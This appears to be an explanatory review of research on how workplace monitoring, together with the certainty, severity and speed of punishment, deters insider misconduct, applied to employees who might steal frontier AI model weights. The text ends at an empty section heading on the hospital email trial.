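# The deterrent effect of workplace monitoring on insider misconduct

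## What deterrence by monitoring means and how it is measured

Workplace monitoring is the recording or review of what people do at work. It includes cameras over supermarket tills, logs of the patient files that a nurse opens, and software that searches a restaurant's sales data for signs of theft. Employers monitor partly to catch people who steal or break rules, and partly in the hope that people who know about the monitoring will not try. That hope rests on the theory of deterrence, which the philosopher Cesare Beccaria set out for criminal punishment more than 250 years ago. Criminologists, economists and information-security researchers have since tested the theory in many settings. Developers of the most capable ("frontier") AI models now also have reason to want to know whether monitoring deters misconduct, since some of their staff can access valuable files that they could steal.

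A researcher at such a company might open a checkpoint, a saved copy of a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), knowing that the session records every command. According to the research organisation RAND (2024), anyone who copies the weights avoids the cost of training, reportedly $78 million in computing for GPT-4, and can then run the model cheaply without restrictions or monitoring. A leak also can't be reversed, so a thief needs to succeed only once.

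### Deterrence and its neighbours

The recording could make theft less likely in several ways. Deterrence occurs when the researcher considers copying the file but refrains for fear of being caught and punished. The strength of that fear depends on how likely and how severe the researcher thinks punishment would be. Blocking works regardless of what the researcher believes, because software attached to the session rejects the copy command. A reviewer may also see the transfer begin and cut off access before the file has left the company. Finally, the recording could reduce theft through selection, a change in who works at the company. The employer dismisses the people it catches, some dishonest employees leave because they now gain less from the job, and others never apply.

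These are easy to confuse because they all reduce theft, but they call for different designs. A blocking rule works even on someone who has never heard of it, while deterrence works only if staff believe they might be caught. A company could therefore, in principle, deter staff with a recorder whose output nobody reads, until they find out.

*Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2013) separated changed behaviour from selection in 392 US restaurants that adopted software for detecting theft by waiters. It compared theft before and after adoption both across each restaurant's staff, regardless of turnover, and for each individual waiter. Detectable theft fell by five to six cents per hour worked in both comparisons. If the restaurants had only replaced thieves with honest people, the comparison for individual waiters would have shown little or no fall. Waiters with a record of past theft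 did leave more often than others, so there was some selection, but it accounts for little of the fall.

The researcher with the checkpoint is an insider, a person with authorised access to an organisation's premises, systems or information. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) uses the term more broadly. Its *Insider Threat Mitigation* guidance includes anyone who has or had such access or knowledge, including former staff, and its *Defining Insider Threats* also covers harm from complacent and unintentional acts. Fear of punishment may make people a little more careful, but it is better suited to influencing decisions. Research on deterrence therefore mostly concerns insider misconduct, meaning deliberate theft or rule-breaking by an insider, from minor policy violations to espionage.

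In *Deterrence*, a review of research on crime, Nagin distinguishes two forms of deterrence. General deterrence is the effect of threatened punishment on people at large, and specific deterrence is the effect of undergoing punishment on a person's later conduct. Harsher punishment does not necessarily strengthen specific deterrence. Nagin concludes that prison, compared with milder sanctions, either leaves reoffending unchanged or slightly raises it. He distinguishes both forms from incapacitation, which prevents crimes by keeping prisoners locked up. The workplace equivalent of incapacitation is dismissing an employee or revoking their password.

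A trial at a large academic medical centre found evidence of specific deterrence. Between January and July 2018 the centre's monitoring system flagged 444 employees who had opened the records of patients they were not treating. *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022) compared 219 of them, who received an email that same night, with 225 who received none. The email told the employee that the hospital had identified the access and that such access was a privacy violation. Four of the warned employees (2%) did it again, compared with 90 of the others (40%). The same software monitored both groups, and the hospital held back all discipline until the trial was over, so detection evidently deterred employees only when they were told about it.

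This result calls for caution. The email reminded people of a rule as well as frightening them, so some may have stopped because they had not taken the rule seriously before. Of the 326 repeat violations in the unwarned group, 313 involved the same patient as the first one, which looks more like curiosity about an acquaintance than a plan to sell data. Jiang and colleagues label the trial "nonrandomized" but describe random selection, and Culbertson is affiliated with Protenus, a company that sells this kind of monitoring. Specific deterrence is also harder to apply to model weights, because it begins after the first offence, and someone who has already copied the weights has no need to come back. It could still help if a thief starts with small violations and the company responds to those.

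### Known and covert monitoring

Known monitoring is recording or review that the employer has told the monitored person about, while covert monitoring is recording that the employer keeps secret. The European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *López Ribalda and Others v. Spain* (2019) describes a Spanish supermarket that used both at once. On 15 June 2009 the manager, who suspected theft, installed visible cameras at the entrances and exits and told the staff about them at a meeting. He also hid cameras above the tills and told no one. According to the dismissal letters, by 18 June the hidden cameras had filmed cashiers scanning goods for customers and colleagues and then cancelling the purchases. The company dismissed fourteen people.

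The hidden cameras detected a good deal during those four days, but they could not deter anyone because employees did not know about them. A Catalan court that upheld the dismissals accepted that the company "rightly feared that knowledge of the monitoring system would defeat its purpose", which was to obtain proof. An employer who mainly wanted to reduce theft would tell everyone about the cameras. Covert monitoring can start to deter once employees learn of it, and after fourteen dismissals the remaining cashiers had good reason to wonder whether any given till was being filmed.

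Monitoring can also be publicly known while its details stay secret. Lojack is a hidden radio transmitter that lets the police trace a stolen car. Thieves can't tell which cars have one, so installing it doesn't make a particular car less likely to be stolen. Ayres and Levitt, in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, nonetheless found that car theft fell sharply where Lojack was available, while other crimes changed little. *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area*, an NBER summary of their work, reports that car theft has fallen since Lojack's introduction by 50% in Boston, 35% in Newark and almost 20% in Los Angeles and Long Beach. These are raw declines, and other causes may account for part of them, though a general improvement in public order is a less likely explanation because other crimes changed little. An employer can do something similar by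 announcing that reviewers check some sessions without saying which.

### Why recorded violations mislead

Deterred violations never happen, and an employer's records contain only the violations that somebody noticed. Suppose a company has 100 violations a year and detects 10 of them. It then introduces monitoring that employees know about, which deters half of the violations and makes the rest much easier to detect.

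| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| True violations | 100 | 50 |
| Detection rate | 10% | 40% |
| Recorded violations | 10 | 20 |
| Undetected violations | 90 | 30 |

Recorded violations equal true violations multiplied by the detection rate, so a security team's log can grow while misconduct falls. If staff commit 100 violations in a year and the team detects 10% of them, the log contains 10. If monitoring then raises the detection rate to 40% and halves true violations to 50, the log doubles to 20. At that detection rate, true violations would have to fall below 25 before the log showed any decline. The log can also shrink without any deterrence. If staff learn to hide the same 100 violations and the detection rate drops from 10% to 5%, recorded violations fall from 10 to 5 although the monitoring has deterred nobody.

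Police statistics have the same defect. When a city hires more officers, victims may report more crimes, so recorded crime can rise while actual crime falls. *The Relationship Between Crime Reporting and Police* (Levitt, 1998) estimated this bias using surveys of victims in 26 American cities, which count crimes whether or not the police heard of them; national victim surveys from 1973 to 1991; and the ratio of other crimes to murders, which assumes that the police learn of nearly every murder. The estimated bias was small. Each additional officer was associated with roughly five more reports of serious crimes that would otherwise have gone unreported. For thefts from households, a 10% increase in officers was associated with a rise in the reporting rate from 26.0% to 26.4%.

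That is less reassuring for workplaces. The size of a police force only slightly affects what victims report, whereas employers buy monitoring software to raise the share of misconduct they detect, and the software may multiply that share.

Nagin also distinguishes between police as "apprehension agents", who catch offenders after a crime, and as "sentinels", whose presence prevents the crime. He thinks most of the deterrence from policing comes from the sentinel role. If so, arrests per reported crime misstate the risk that deters people, because they leave out the opportunities that would-be offenders passed up as too dangerous. Similarly, if a researcher reads the notice about recording, reconsiders and closes the checkpoint, no log records the misconduct that was deterred.

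One way around this problem is to use the same test for misconduct before and after monitoring begins. In the restaurant study by Pierce and colleagues, the software's vendor ran its theft-detection algorithm on sales data from both periods, although managers saw alerts only after their own restaurant had adopted the product. The algorithm reports only flagrant cases, the "tip of the theft iceberg", but it applies the same standard throughout. The comparison would still be misleading if waiters switched to methods of theft that the algorithm cannot detect.

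Another way is to count losses without using the monitoring. The Spanish manager knew he had a problem before he installed any hidden cameras, because stock and sales did not match. The gap was €7,780 in February 2009 and €24,614 in June. A stock count includes shoplifting and clerical errors along with theft by staff, but adding a camera does not change how the count is done. An inventory cannot reveal the theft of model weights, because a thief who copies them leaves the original in place. An AI company can, however, estimate its detection rate directly by asking trusted testers to try to copy a dummy file and counting how many attempts the monitoring detects.

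### What each kind of evidence can show

The most direct evidence comes from field experiments, in which researchers randomly assign monitoring to some employees or sites in a real workplace. Random assignment makes the groups alike in other respects, so if researchers measure conduct the same way in both, the monitoring caused any later difference. The hospital trial comes close to this design. It also has the typical limits of such experiments, since it covered one employer for seven months and involved an offence that many people regard as minor.

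Staggered roll-outs are nearly as good if the installation dates are unrelated to misconduct. Monitoring reaches different sites on different dates, and researchers compare the change at sites that have it with the change at sites still waiting, a method called difference-in-differences. If weekly theft drops from $100 to $70 where the software is running and from $100 to $90 where it is not, the estimated effect is $20, because $10 of the drop would have happened anyway. In practice, the dates usually are related to misconduct. The supermarket installed its cameras after months of heavy losses, and losses at a peak tend to fall back whatever the manager does. Nagin describes a similar flaw in early research on prisons, where crime rates and punishments influenced each other, so researchers could not tell which was the cause. Pierce and colleagues were less exposed to this problem because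 installation dates in the restaurants they studied followed the travel schedule of the vendor's team.

Laboratory cheating tasks avoid the measurement problem. In a common version, participants roll a die in private and are paid more for reporting higher numbers. Honest reports of a fair die average 3.5, so a higher average shows how much the group lied without identifying who did. Experimenters can also set the chance of a check at exactly 5% or 50%, which no employer can do. But participants risk only a few dollars and brief embarrassment, not their careers, so these tasks can help show whether a mechanism exists but are poor guides to the size of its effect at work.

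Surveys of intentions are easy to run and numerous, but they provide much weaker evidence. *Deterrence approach on the compliance with electronic medical records privacy policy* analysed 303 responses from employees of a large Taiwanese medical centre. Employees who thought punishment more certain or more severe also expressed a stronger intention to follow the privacy rules, and computer monitoring altered the link between certainty and intention. The study did not observe what these employees then did with patient records. It is also unclear whether their beliefs about punishment produced their intentions, because a conscientious person may intend to comply anyway and also assume that violators get caught. Surveys about breaking an employer's rules are also least reliable for people who plan to break them.

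Files on insiders whom an organisation has caught contain the most serious cases, but they are the least informative about how often deterrence works, because they leave out people whom monitoring deterred and people who succeeded unnoticed. *Insider Threat* (2024), from the US Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), cites figures on known American spies: 80% had shown behaviour of security concern, 25% had been through a life crisis, and 70% had volunteered. The 80% may be too high for spies in general, because spies who behaved oddly may have been easier to catch. A file can still refute the claim that monitoring deters everyone, since that takes only one spy who knew of the monitoring and carried on. It may also show what that person believed about the risk, which experiments rarely uncover.

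Even a well-run field experiment probably could not measure whether monitoring deters the theft of model weights, because such thefts are too rare. Suppose, for illustration, that one employee in a thousand would steal weights in a given year and that monitoring halves the rate. A one-year trial with 1,000 monitored and 1,000 unmonitored employees would then produce, on average, half a theft in the monitored group and one in the other. In about 22% of such trials neither group would have a theft, and in most of the rest there would be too few to distinguish a halving from chance. Researchers can measure deterrence only where violations are common, as with waiters' scams and nurses' snooping. How far those results apply to someone tempted to steal a frontier model depends on whether that person weighs the risk of being caught in a similar way.

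## Certainty and severity of punishment

An employer who wants to deter theft can make punishment more likely or make it harsher. Reviewing more session logs raises certainty, the probability that a violation is detected and punished. Dismissing thieves instead of warning them raises severity, the harm the punishment does to the person who receives it. Reviewers are expensive, while a harsher rule costs almost nothing to write, so employers would have good reason to prefer severity if the two deterred equally well.

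### Becker's model

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, treats an offence as an ordinary economic choice. People offend if they expect more from the offence than from using their time and resources in another way. Offenders in this model have the same basic motives as everyone else but face different benefits and costs. The value they expect from an offence is

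EU = p·U(Y − f) + (1 − p)·U(Y)

where p is the probability of punishment, f is the cost of the punishment expressed in money, Y is the person's income including the gain from the offence, and U(x) is the value (utility) that the person places on an income of x. With probability p the offender pays f, and otherwise the offender pays nothing.

Raising either p or f makes the offence less attractive. To see which matters more, compare equal percentage increases. A 1% rise in p lowers EU by 1% of p·[U(Y) − U(Y − f)]. A 1% rise in f lowers it by about 1% of p·f·U′(Y − f), where U′ is the value of one more unit of money. Dividing both by p·f shows that certainty deters more when

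[U(Y) − U(Y − f)] / f > U′(Y − f)

The left side is the average value of each unit of money that the punishment takes away. The right side is the value of one unit to someone who has just paid the punishment. The left side is larger for people who prefer risk, which economists define as valuing each extra unit of money more as they have more of it. For people who are averse to risk, each extra unit is worth less than the one before, and severity deters more than certainty.

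Suppose someone with an income of 2,500 faces a 5% chance of losing 1,000. The employer can double either the probability or the loss, and the expected loss is 100 either way. The table shows the certain loss the person would find equally bad, using a simple utility function for each attitude to risk.

| Attitude to risk | 10% chance of losing 1,000 | 5% chance of losing 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Averse (U = √x) | 111 | 136 |
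| Indifferent (U = x) | 100 | 100 |
| Prefers risk (U = x²) | 81 | 61 |

Judges in Becker's day generally believed that offenders respond more to the certainty of punishment than to its severity. In his model, this implies that offenders like risk, at least over the range of punishments they face. Early estimates for seven serious crimes in the United States were consistent with this. People who have chosen a steady salary seem less likely to like risk, so if certainty also matters more at work, the reason may be different.

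One possible reason that certainty deters more than severity is that people care less about punishment in the distant future. Becker measures a prison sentence as the discounted sum of lost earnings and lost freedom, so later years weigh less than earlier ones. If a person gives each year 20% less weight than the year before, a ten-year sentence weighs about 4.5 times as much as its first year alone, and a twenty-year sentence about 4.9 times as much. Doubling the sentence adds only 11% to its deterrent weight, whereas doubling the chance of conviction doubles the expected punishment. Discounting has this effect even on someone who is indifferent to risk.

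The model also shows why a government might prefer severe punishment to more certain punishment. Catching and convicting people takes the time of police, judges and juries. If offenders were indifferent to risk, a government could cut the probability of conviction almost to zero, raise punishments to match, and get the same deterrence for less money. Becker suggests that this explains why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries convicted few offenders but punished them harshly. Employers can do this only to a limited extent, because they can dismiss a thief, sue and call the police, but can't impose a heavier penalty to make up for not checking the logs.

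### The chain from violation to sanction

The certainty of punishment is the product of several probabilities. For criminal justice, Nagin lists the probabilities of apprehension, prosecution, conviction and sanction, each conditional on the one before. Workplace punishment depends on a similar chain of steps. The system must record the act, someone must review the record and recognise a violation, the company must attribute it to the right person, and a manager must act on it.

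Suppose these steps have probabilities of 0.95, 0.10, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.8. Then

p = 0.95 × 0.10 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 3.4%

An employer with these figures could truthfully tell staff that it records 95% of what they do, yet a thief would escape punishment more than 96% of the time. If a theft brings in 50 and punishment costs the thief 1,000, the expected punishment is 34 and the theft pays. If the employer doubles the share of records it reviews, to 20%, the chance of punishment rises to 6.8% and the expected punishment to 68, so the theft no longer pays for someone who is indifferent to risk.

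The next table shows what happens if the company makes one step perfect and leaves the rest alone.

| Step made perfect | Certainty | Expected punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Recording (from 0.95) | 3.6% | 36 |
| Review (from 0.10) | 34.2% | 342 |
| Recognition (from 0.5) | 6.8% | 68 |
| Attribution (from 0.9) | 3.8% | 38 |
| Action (from 0.8) | 4.3% | 43 |

The company could make this theft unprofitable by reviewing its records better or recognizing theft more reliably. It could also raise the punishment from 1,000 to about 1,460, but that may be impossible if it already dismisses thieves. More cameras or more detailed logs would be nearly useless because the company already records almost everything.

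The arithmetic applies to records picked at random, but companies rarely pick them that way. If software sends the most suspicious 10% of records to reviewers, the chance that they see a given theft could be far higher than 10%. The calculation also uses the true probabilities, while an employee acts on their own estimate of p, which may be very different.

Repeated theft also raises the chance of punishment. If each theft carries an independent 3.4% risk, someone who steals twenty times has about an even chance of being punished at least once. That helps deter waiters who skim from the till every week, but a person who copies model weights may need to do it only once and stands to gain more. If a buyer offered an employee $1 million for the weights, a 3.4% risk would outweigh the offer only if punishment cost the employee more than $29 million. At a risk of 50%, the figure falls to $2 million,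 which a ruined career and a prison term might cost a well-paid researcher. When the gain is that large, the certainty of punishment has to be high for any realistic punishment to deter.

### What criminology has found

Nagin's 2013 review of deterrence research refined the old principle that certainty matters more than severity. Nagin writes that the evidence for certainty is almost exclusively about the probability of being caught. Researchers know much less about whether a higher chance of conviction or imprisonment after arrest would deter anyone. In the workplace, his conclusion supports investing in the steps that lead to catching the right person, but leaves open how much it helps to punish a larger share of those caught.

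His evidence on severity comes mainly from changes in prison sentences. In Richmond, Virginia, a programme that exposed felons caught with guns to much longer federal sentences had no apparent effect on gun homicide. In Florida, offending did not fall detectably when young people turned 18 and became subject to adult courts. A national survey of young men found that reaching the adult age raised their estimate of the chance of jail for car theft by 5.2 percentage points, but there was no convincing evidence that they offended less. Under California's "three strikes" law, by contrast, people with two strikes, who faced 25 years or more for a third, had arrest rates about 20% lower than similar people with one. The cost of the extra imprisonment still probably far exceeded the benefit from avoided crimes.

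Police presence has a more consistent record. During terrorism alerts in Washington, D.C., the number of police around the National Mall reportedly rose by half, and crime fell. The alerts had nothing to do with local crime, so the extra police are a likely cause of the drop. In a Minneapolis experiment, researchers doubled patrols at randomly chosen high-crime spots and recorded 6% to 13% fewer calls about crime. The US National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), which summarizes Nagin's review, calls the certainty of being caught "vastly more powerful" than the punishment.

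Punishment itself still matters. Nagin also describes an experiment in which the imminent threat of a short time in jail gave people a powerful incentive to pay overdue court-ordered fines. Jail was nearly certain for those who refused, but the threat also depended on jail being unpleasant. He concludes that deterrence rises quickly as punishment increases from zero and then levels off, so adding years to a long sentence achieves little. His review for economists likewise found at most a modest effect from lengthening sentences that were already long.

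Some of the punishment also comes from being caught. Someone who is arrested can lose the respect of friends and family, and perhaps their job, whatever a court later decides. Nagin gives these informal consequences as one explanation for why certainty is an effective deterrent. They probably matter at least as much in an office, where an investigation alone can damage someone's reputation among colleagues.

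Police patrols are visible, unlike most workplace monitoring. When German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force in September 1944, street crimes such as robbery rose sharply, but fraud changed less. Insider misconduct usually resembles fraud more than robbery. Hiring more people to read logs that staff never see may therefore deter less than the policing studies imply, unless staff learn that someone reads the logs.

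### What employees report

In 1979 and 1980, 9,175 randomly selected employees of 47 American retailers, hospitals and electronics manufacturers answered an anonymous postal survey about theft from their employers. About a third of the retail and hospital staff and 28% of the manufacturing staff admitted to some theft in the past year. Much of it was petty, such as misusing a staff discount or taking bandages home. Respondents also reported whether they believed they would be caught if they took something, and how they thought management would react, from doing nothing to informing the police.

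The survey's published counts give the following shares of employees who reported above-average theft.

| | Expected a milder reaction | Expected a harsher reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Thought they would not be caught | 51% | 39% |
| Thought they would be caught | 24% | 15% |

Theft was lower among employees who expected to be caught and among those who expected a harsher reaction, but certainty had the stronger association. The odds of above-average theft were 3.5 times as high among employees who thought they would get away with it as among those who did not, and 1.9 times as high among employees who expected a milder reaction as among those who expected a harsher one. Both associations were weaker among employees aged 25 or under than among older employees.

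These figures don't settle the comparison between p and f, because the survey split people into two groups on each question and there is no reason to think the two splits represent equal percentage changes. Employees also reported current beliefs but past thefts, and people who stole without consequences may have learned from it that the risk is low. Earlier researchers had likewise related current beliefs about severity to past crimes, so Paternoster and Iovanni surveyed the same people repeatedly in *The Deterrent Effect of Perceived Severity*.

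The table also fits Becker's model imperfectly. In the model, the effect of a harsher punishment is proportional to the probability of being caught, so someone who feels sure of escaping should barely care about it. Yet among employees who thought they would not be caught, theft was 12 points lower for those who expected a harsher reaction, compared with only 9 points lower among employees who thought they would be caught. Some employees in the first group presumably still saw a small risk. Conscientious people may also both steal less and expect a harsher reaction, in which case part of the apparent effect of severity is not deterrence.

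Information-security researchers have run many more surveys of this kind. They borrowed deterrence theory from criminology in the 1980s (Siponen, Soliman and Vance, 2021, *Common Misunderstandings of Deterrence Theory in Information Systems Research*), and it is now among the most common theories in their field. The surveys' results conflict. *A summary of prior studies on employee noncompliance behavior* lists several surveys in which certainty predicted intentions and severity did not, others in which severity mattered more, and some in which neither had a detectable effect.

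Meta-analyses pool the results of many studies to give a clearer average. *A Meta-Analysis of Deterrence Theory in Information Security Policy Compliance Research* (Trang and Brendel, 2019) combined 35 studies with 10,547 observations. *Understanding Deterrence Theory in Security Compliance Behavior* (Abed and Weistroffer, 2016) combined 13 studies of employees' intentions to comply. Both report correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect positive one.

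| Correlation with compliance | Trang and Brendel | Abed and Weistroffer |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty of sanctions | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Severity of sanctions | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Speed of sanctions | 0.22 | 0.11 |

In both analyses, certainty of punishment correlates slightly more strongly with compliance than severity does. In Trang and Brendel's data, the 95% confidence intervals for certainty (0.28 to 0.39) and severity (0.22 to 0.35) overlap. Based on the squared correlations, beliefs about certainty account for only about 11% of the differences in compliance between respondents, and beliefs about severity for about 8%.

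Cram, Proudfoot and D'Arcy pooled 25 studies in *Seeing the forest and the trees* (2017) and found that rewards and punishments were relatively weakly linked to compliance, while personal attitudes, norms and beliefs were important. They later expanded the analysis to 95 papers. *A summary of prior studies on employee noncompliance behavior* reports that this 2019 version found medium effects, between 0.30 and 0.50, for both certainty of detection and severity of punishment. These averages do not support the large advantage for certainty over severity that criminologists report.

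Trang and Brendel also estimate that the true correlations vary widely, from 0.11 to 0.56 for certainty and from 0.04 to 0.54 for severity in most settings. Culture explains some of this variation. In countries where people more readily accept unequal power, such as China and South Korea, the correlation for certainty was 0.56, compared with 0.29 in countries such as the United States and Germany. Certainty also predicted compliance better in cultures that are less comfortable with uncertainty (0.45 against 0.32). An AI company with staff from many countries should not expect an announcement about monitoring to affect them all equally.

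### Why the surveys favour severity more than criminology does

Surveys may overstate the effect of severity because they mostly measure what people say they would do. Of the 53 publications in *A summary of prior studies on employee noncompliance behavior*, 49 relied entirely on self-reported data. People can easily tell a researcher that the threat of dismissal would stop them, even if it would not. Beliefs about punishment can also differ from conduct, as with the young men who saw a higher risk of jail once they reached the adult age but did not clearly offend less.

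Trang and Brendel looked for a related difference and found none that was statistically significant. In studies that used a hypothetical scenario, the correlations were 0.35 for severity and 0.28 for certainty, while in studies that asked about the respondent's own workplace, they were 0.27 and 0.37. This comparison does not test the explanation, because the workplace studies also relied on questionnaires, and some of their questions were about future intentions. The survey of employee theft asked about past acts, and theft was clearly more strongly related to certainty than to severity. That fits the explanation, but it is only one survey, and respondents could have lied about their thefts.

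Another possible cause is shared-method bias, a spurious correlation that appears when the same person answers every question on the same form. Some respondents present themselves as law-abiding throughout, or tick high numbers regardless of the question. Suppose the real correlations with compliance were 0.20 for certainty and 0.05 for severity, and the bias added 0.15 to both. The measured correlations would then be 0.35 and 0.20, so certainty's would be less than twice severity's instead of four times as large. Shared-method bias could therefore make certainty's relative advantage look smaller, but it would not by itself make severity's correlation the larger one.

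The questions used to measure certainty and severity further blur the difference between them. Trang and Brendel give an example of a severity item, that if I did this, "I would probably be sanctioned", which is about probability. One of their examples for certainty is about whether the employer properly monitors computer use, which covers only the first steps of the chain. Since the two sets of questions overlap this much, similar correlations are hardly surprising.

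Most security surveys concern minor violations, such as private internet use or failing to lock a computer, which may explain why deterrence looks weak in general. Employees rarely expect serious punishment for these violations, and *A summary of prior studies on employee noncompliance behavior* lists a 2021 survey in which neither certainty nor severity had much effect on personal internet use. The focus on minor violations does not explain why severity appears so important, however. If it were inflating the role of severity, certainty should matter more than severity in studies of more serious conduct, but Trang and Brendel found the reverse. The correlation for severity was 0.40 in malicious or partly malicious contexts and 0.24 in others, while the correlation for certainty was slightly, but not significantly, lower in the malicious contexts. This finding is limited evidence about espionage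 or the theft of valuable files, since only one study in the malicious group examined fully malicious conduct, which was software piracy.

A lack of variation could distort the comparison too. If everyone in a survey holds the same belief about punishment, that belief cannot explain why some of them comply and others do not. Abed and Weistroffer suggest that formal punishment is usually so unlikely that people's estimates of certainty differ little. This would hide part of certainty's effect. In the employee-theft survey, though, beliefs about certainty varied a good deal, since about 31% thought they would escape detection and 69% thought they would not. Severity should also look weaker when all the respondents work under one disciplinary code, because their beliefs about it would vary little.

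The most convincing explanation is that the two fields study different ranges of punishment. Criminologists mostly ask whether a long prison sentence deters more than a slightly shorter one. Employees face penalties ranging from a quiet word from a manager to losing their job. If deterrence rises steeply at first and then flattens, as Nagin argues, severity should matter across the range employees face but hardly at all between two long prison sentences. The experiment with unpaid fines supports this, since a short jail term was enough to change behaviour when it was nearly certain.

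If that is right, an employer that responds to theft with a reprimand could deter much more of it by dismissing thieves instead. Harsher punishment would add less deterrence at an AI company that already dismisses and reports anyone who steals weights. That company would probably gain more from raising the chance of catching thieves.

### Speed of punishment

Deterrence theorists since Beccaria and Bentham have also considered the speed of punishment, which they call celerity. The intuition is that a punishment next week frightens people more than the same punishment next year. Tyler (2024) ranks speed behind certainty and ahead of severity.

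In theory, delaying a punishment could either weaken or strengthen its deterrent effect. A person who gives next year 20% less weight will treat a fine of 1,000 due in a year like a fine of 800 due today, so delay weakens the threat. But Nagin points out that people may reasonably want to get an unpleasant punishment over with. Someone who waits a year for a disciplinary hearing also suffers during that year, which could make the whole experience worse.

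There is little evidence on the speed of punishment. The meta-analytic correlation of 0.22 from Trang and Brendel rests on four studies, and the 0.11 from Abed and Weistroffer on two. Both are lower than the corresponding figures for severity, which contradicts Tyler's ranking, but with so few studies the order could easily change. Speed is also hard to measure, because employees may consider a week fast for a serious investigation and slow for a trivial one. The hospital that emailed staff on the night they opened a patient's record did not test a slower warning, so its results cannot show whether speed contributed.

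Fast detection may let a reviewer stop a transfer that is still in progress. For model weights, this is a stronger reason to review logs quickly than any known effect of speed on deterrence.

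## Perceived risk of being caught

A person deciding whether to steal can only weigh the risk they think they face. In the earlier example, the true chance of punishment for a theft was 3.4%. An employee who thinks it is 50% may leave the files alone, while a colleague who is sure that nobody reads the logs may take them. The criminologist Jack Gibbs made perceived risk central to his 1975 account of deterrence. As Siponen and colleagues explain his account, the actual certainty, severity and speed of punishment influence conduct only through people's perceptions of them.

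### How belief and fact come apart

An employee who clicks "accept" on a forty-page policy may never learn that it forbids a particular act, or that anyone checks for violations. Siponen and colleagues point out that deterrence theory assumes people know what is punishable, and question whether employees know company rules as well as citizens know the law.

Employees who know the rule can also underestimate how often compliance is checked. If reviewers read a fifth of all sessions but contact staff only when they find a problem, most employees could work there for years without any sign that reviewers exist. Rumours can raise or lower these estimates. Monitoring seems effective to employees who hear that security caught a thief within an hour, but ineffective if they hear that the same thief had been stealing for three years.

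Research on young men in the United States suggests that their beliefs about the risk of arrest only loosely match the true risk. Lochner (2003), in *Individual Perceptions of the Criminal Justice System*, used repeated surveys of the same people. Those who lived in places with higher arrest rates tended to expect a higher risk of arrest. But Lochner found that beliefs were "largely idiosyncratic" and barely responded to the arrests of unrelated people, although they did respond to a man's own history of crime and arrest.

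Buechel, Feess and Muehlheusser (2020) model two kinds of offender. Sophisticated offenders know the true risk of being caught and behave as Becker assumed. Naive offenders give too much weight to other things, such as their own experience and what happens to people they know. In a workplace with both kinds, better detection would deter the sophisticated employees immediately but might not affect the naive ones until it caught someone they knew. Staff at a frontier AI company are probably more sophisticated in this sense than most employees, because some of them build or run the logging systems, which also makes them harder to bluff about the risk of being caught.

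### Learning from being caught and from getting away with it

Anwar and Loughran (2011), in *Testing a Bayesian learning theory of deterrence among serious juvenile offenders*, modelled how people revise their estimates of the risk of being caught. In Bayesian learning, a person shifts their belief towards new evidence, but shifts it less if the belief already rests on a lot of evidence. Suppose an employee initially estimates the risk at 20%, as firmly as if they had watched ten violations and seen two of them caught. Each violation they commit adds one case to the ten.

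| Employee's own experience | Estimated risk |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| One violation, caught | 27% |
| One violation, not caught | 18% |
| Twenty violations, none caught | 7% |
| Twenty-one violations, only the last caught | 10% |

Catching this employee's first violation leaves their estimate of the risk of being caught 9 points higher than missing it would. After twenty undetected violations, catching the next one makes a difference of only about 3 points.

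Anwar and Loughran tested the theory on data from Pathways to Desistance, a study that followed 1,354 young people in Philadelphia and Phoenix for seven years after a court found them guilty of a serious offence. The participants reported their own crimes, including those the police never discovered, and how likely they thought they were to be caught. Someone who committed one crime and was arrested raised that estimate by 6.3% compared with someone who was not arrested. The effect was weaker among more experienced offenders.

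Loughran, Brame and colleagues (2015), in *Studying Deterrence Among High-Risk Adolescents*, found that an arrest raised a person's estimate of the risk of being caught by about 5% on average, divided by the number of crimes the person had committed in the period. One arrest after five crimes would therefore raise the estimate by only about 1%. Crimes that led to no arrest lowered it.

People's perceived risk of being caught also depends on what happens to those close to them. *Direct and indirect experiential effects in an updating model*, which used the same data, found that relatives who committed crimes and escaped arrest lowered a person's own estimate of the risk of arrest the most. Colleagues on the same team might have a similar influence, whereas a dismissal in a distant office might have as little effect as the arrests of strangers had in Lochner's data.

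In the Pathways data on teenagers with serious criminal records, Loughran and colleagues found that offending fell steadily as the perceived risk of being caught rose from 30% to 90%, and faster above that. Below 30%, a higher perceived risk made no difference. They suggest that offenders do not find such a threat credible. If employees had the same threshold, a company that doubled its true rate of punishment from 3.4% to 6.8% would not deter anyone who knew the figures. But a well-paid researcher has much more to lose than these teenagers, and might take even a 5% risk seriously.

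### What employees know about monitoring

Employers mostly try to raise the perceived risk of being caught by telling people about the rules and the monitoring. In *User Awareness of Security Countermeasures and Its Impact on Information Systems Misuse*, D'Arcy, Hovav and Galletta (2009) surveyed 269 computer users at eight companies, using hypothetical scenarios of misuse. They proposed that people who are aware of countermeasures see punishment as more certain and more severe, which reduces their intention to misuse the company's systems. The results suggest that security training, computer monitoring and awareness of security policies all deter misuse. However, perceived severity mattered more than perceived certainty, and Siponen and colleagues note that certainty had no statistically significant effect on intentions. The influence of both perceptions varied with people's moral standards.

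This is odd if monitoring works by making people expect to be caught. Perhaps employees infer that a company that pays for monitoring takes misuse seriously and will punish it harshly. Most of them may also have already expected to be caught, so differences in perceived certainty explained little. *Do it or else*, a study of an organisation with a robust security programme, likewise found that perceived severity affected intentions and perceived certainty did not. In the Taiwanese hospital survey, *Deterrence approach on the compliance with electronic medical records privacy policy*, certainty had less effect on intentions when employees perceived more monitoring. This fits the second explanation, although all three studies rely on what people said they would do.

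The survey by D'Arcy and colleagues also measured awareness loosely. It asked respondents whether they agreed, for example, that their organisation has specific guidelines on computer use. As Siponen and colleagues observe, the answers reveal little about whether employees know what the guidelines forbid or the punishment for each violation.

One-time surveys have a further limitation if people learn from experience, because they measure respondents at different stages of learning. Siponen and colleagues reviewed 67 empirical studies of deterrence in information security and found full support for deterrence theory in 26, partial support in 27 and no support in 14. They think these differences in learning could help explain why the results conflict.

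### The hospital email trial

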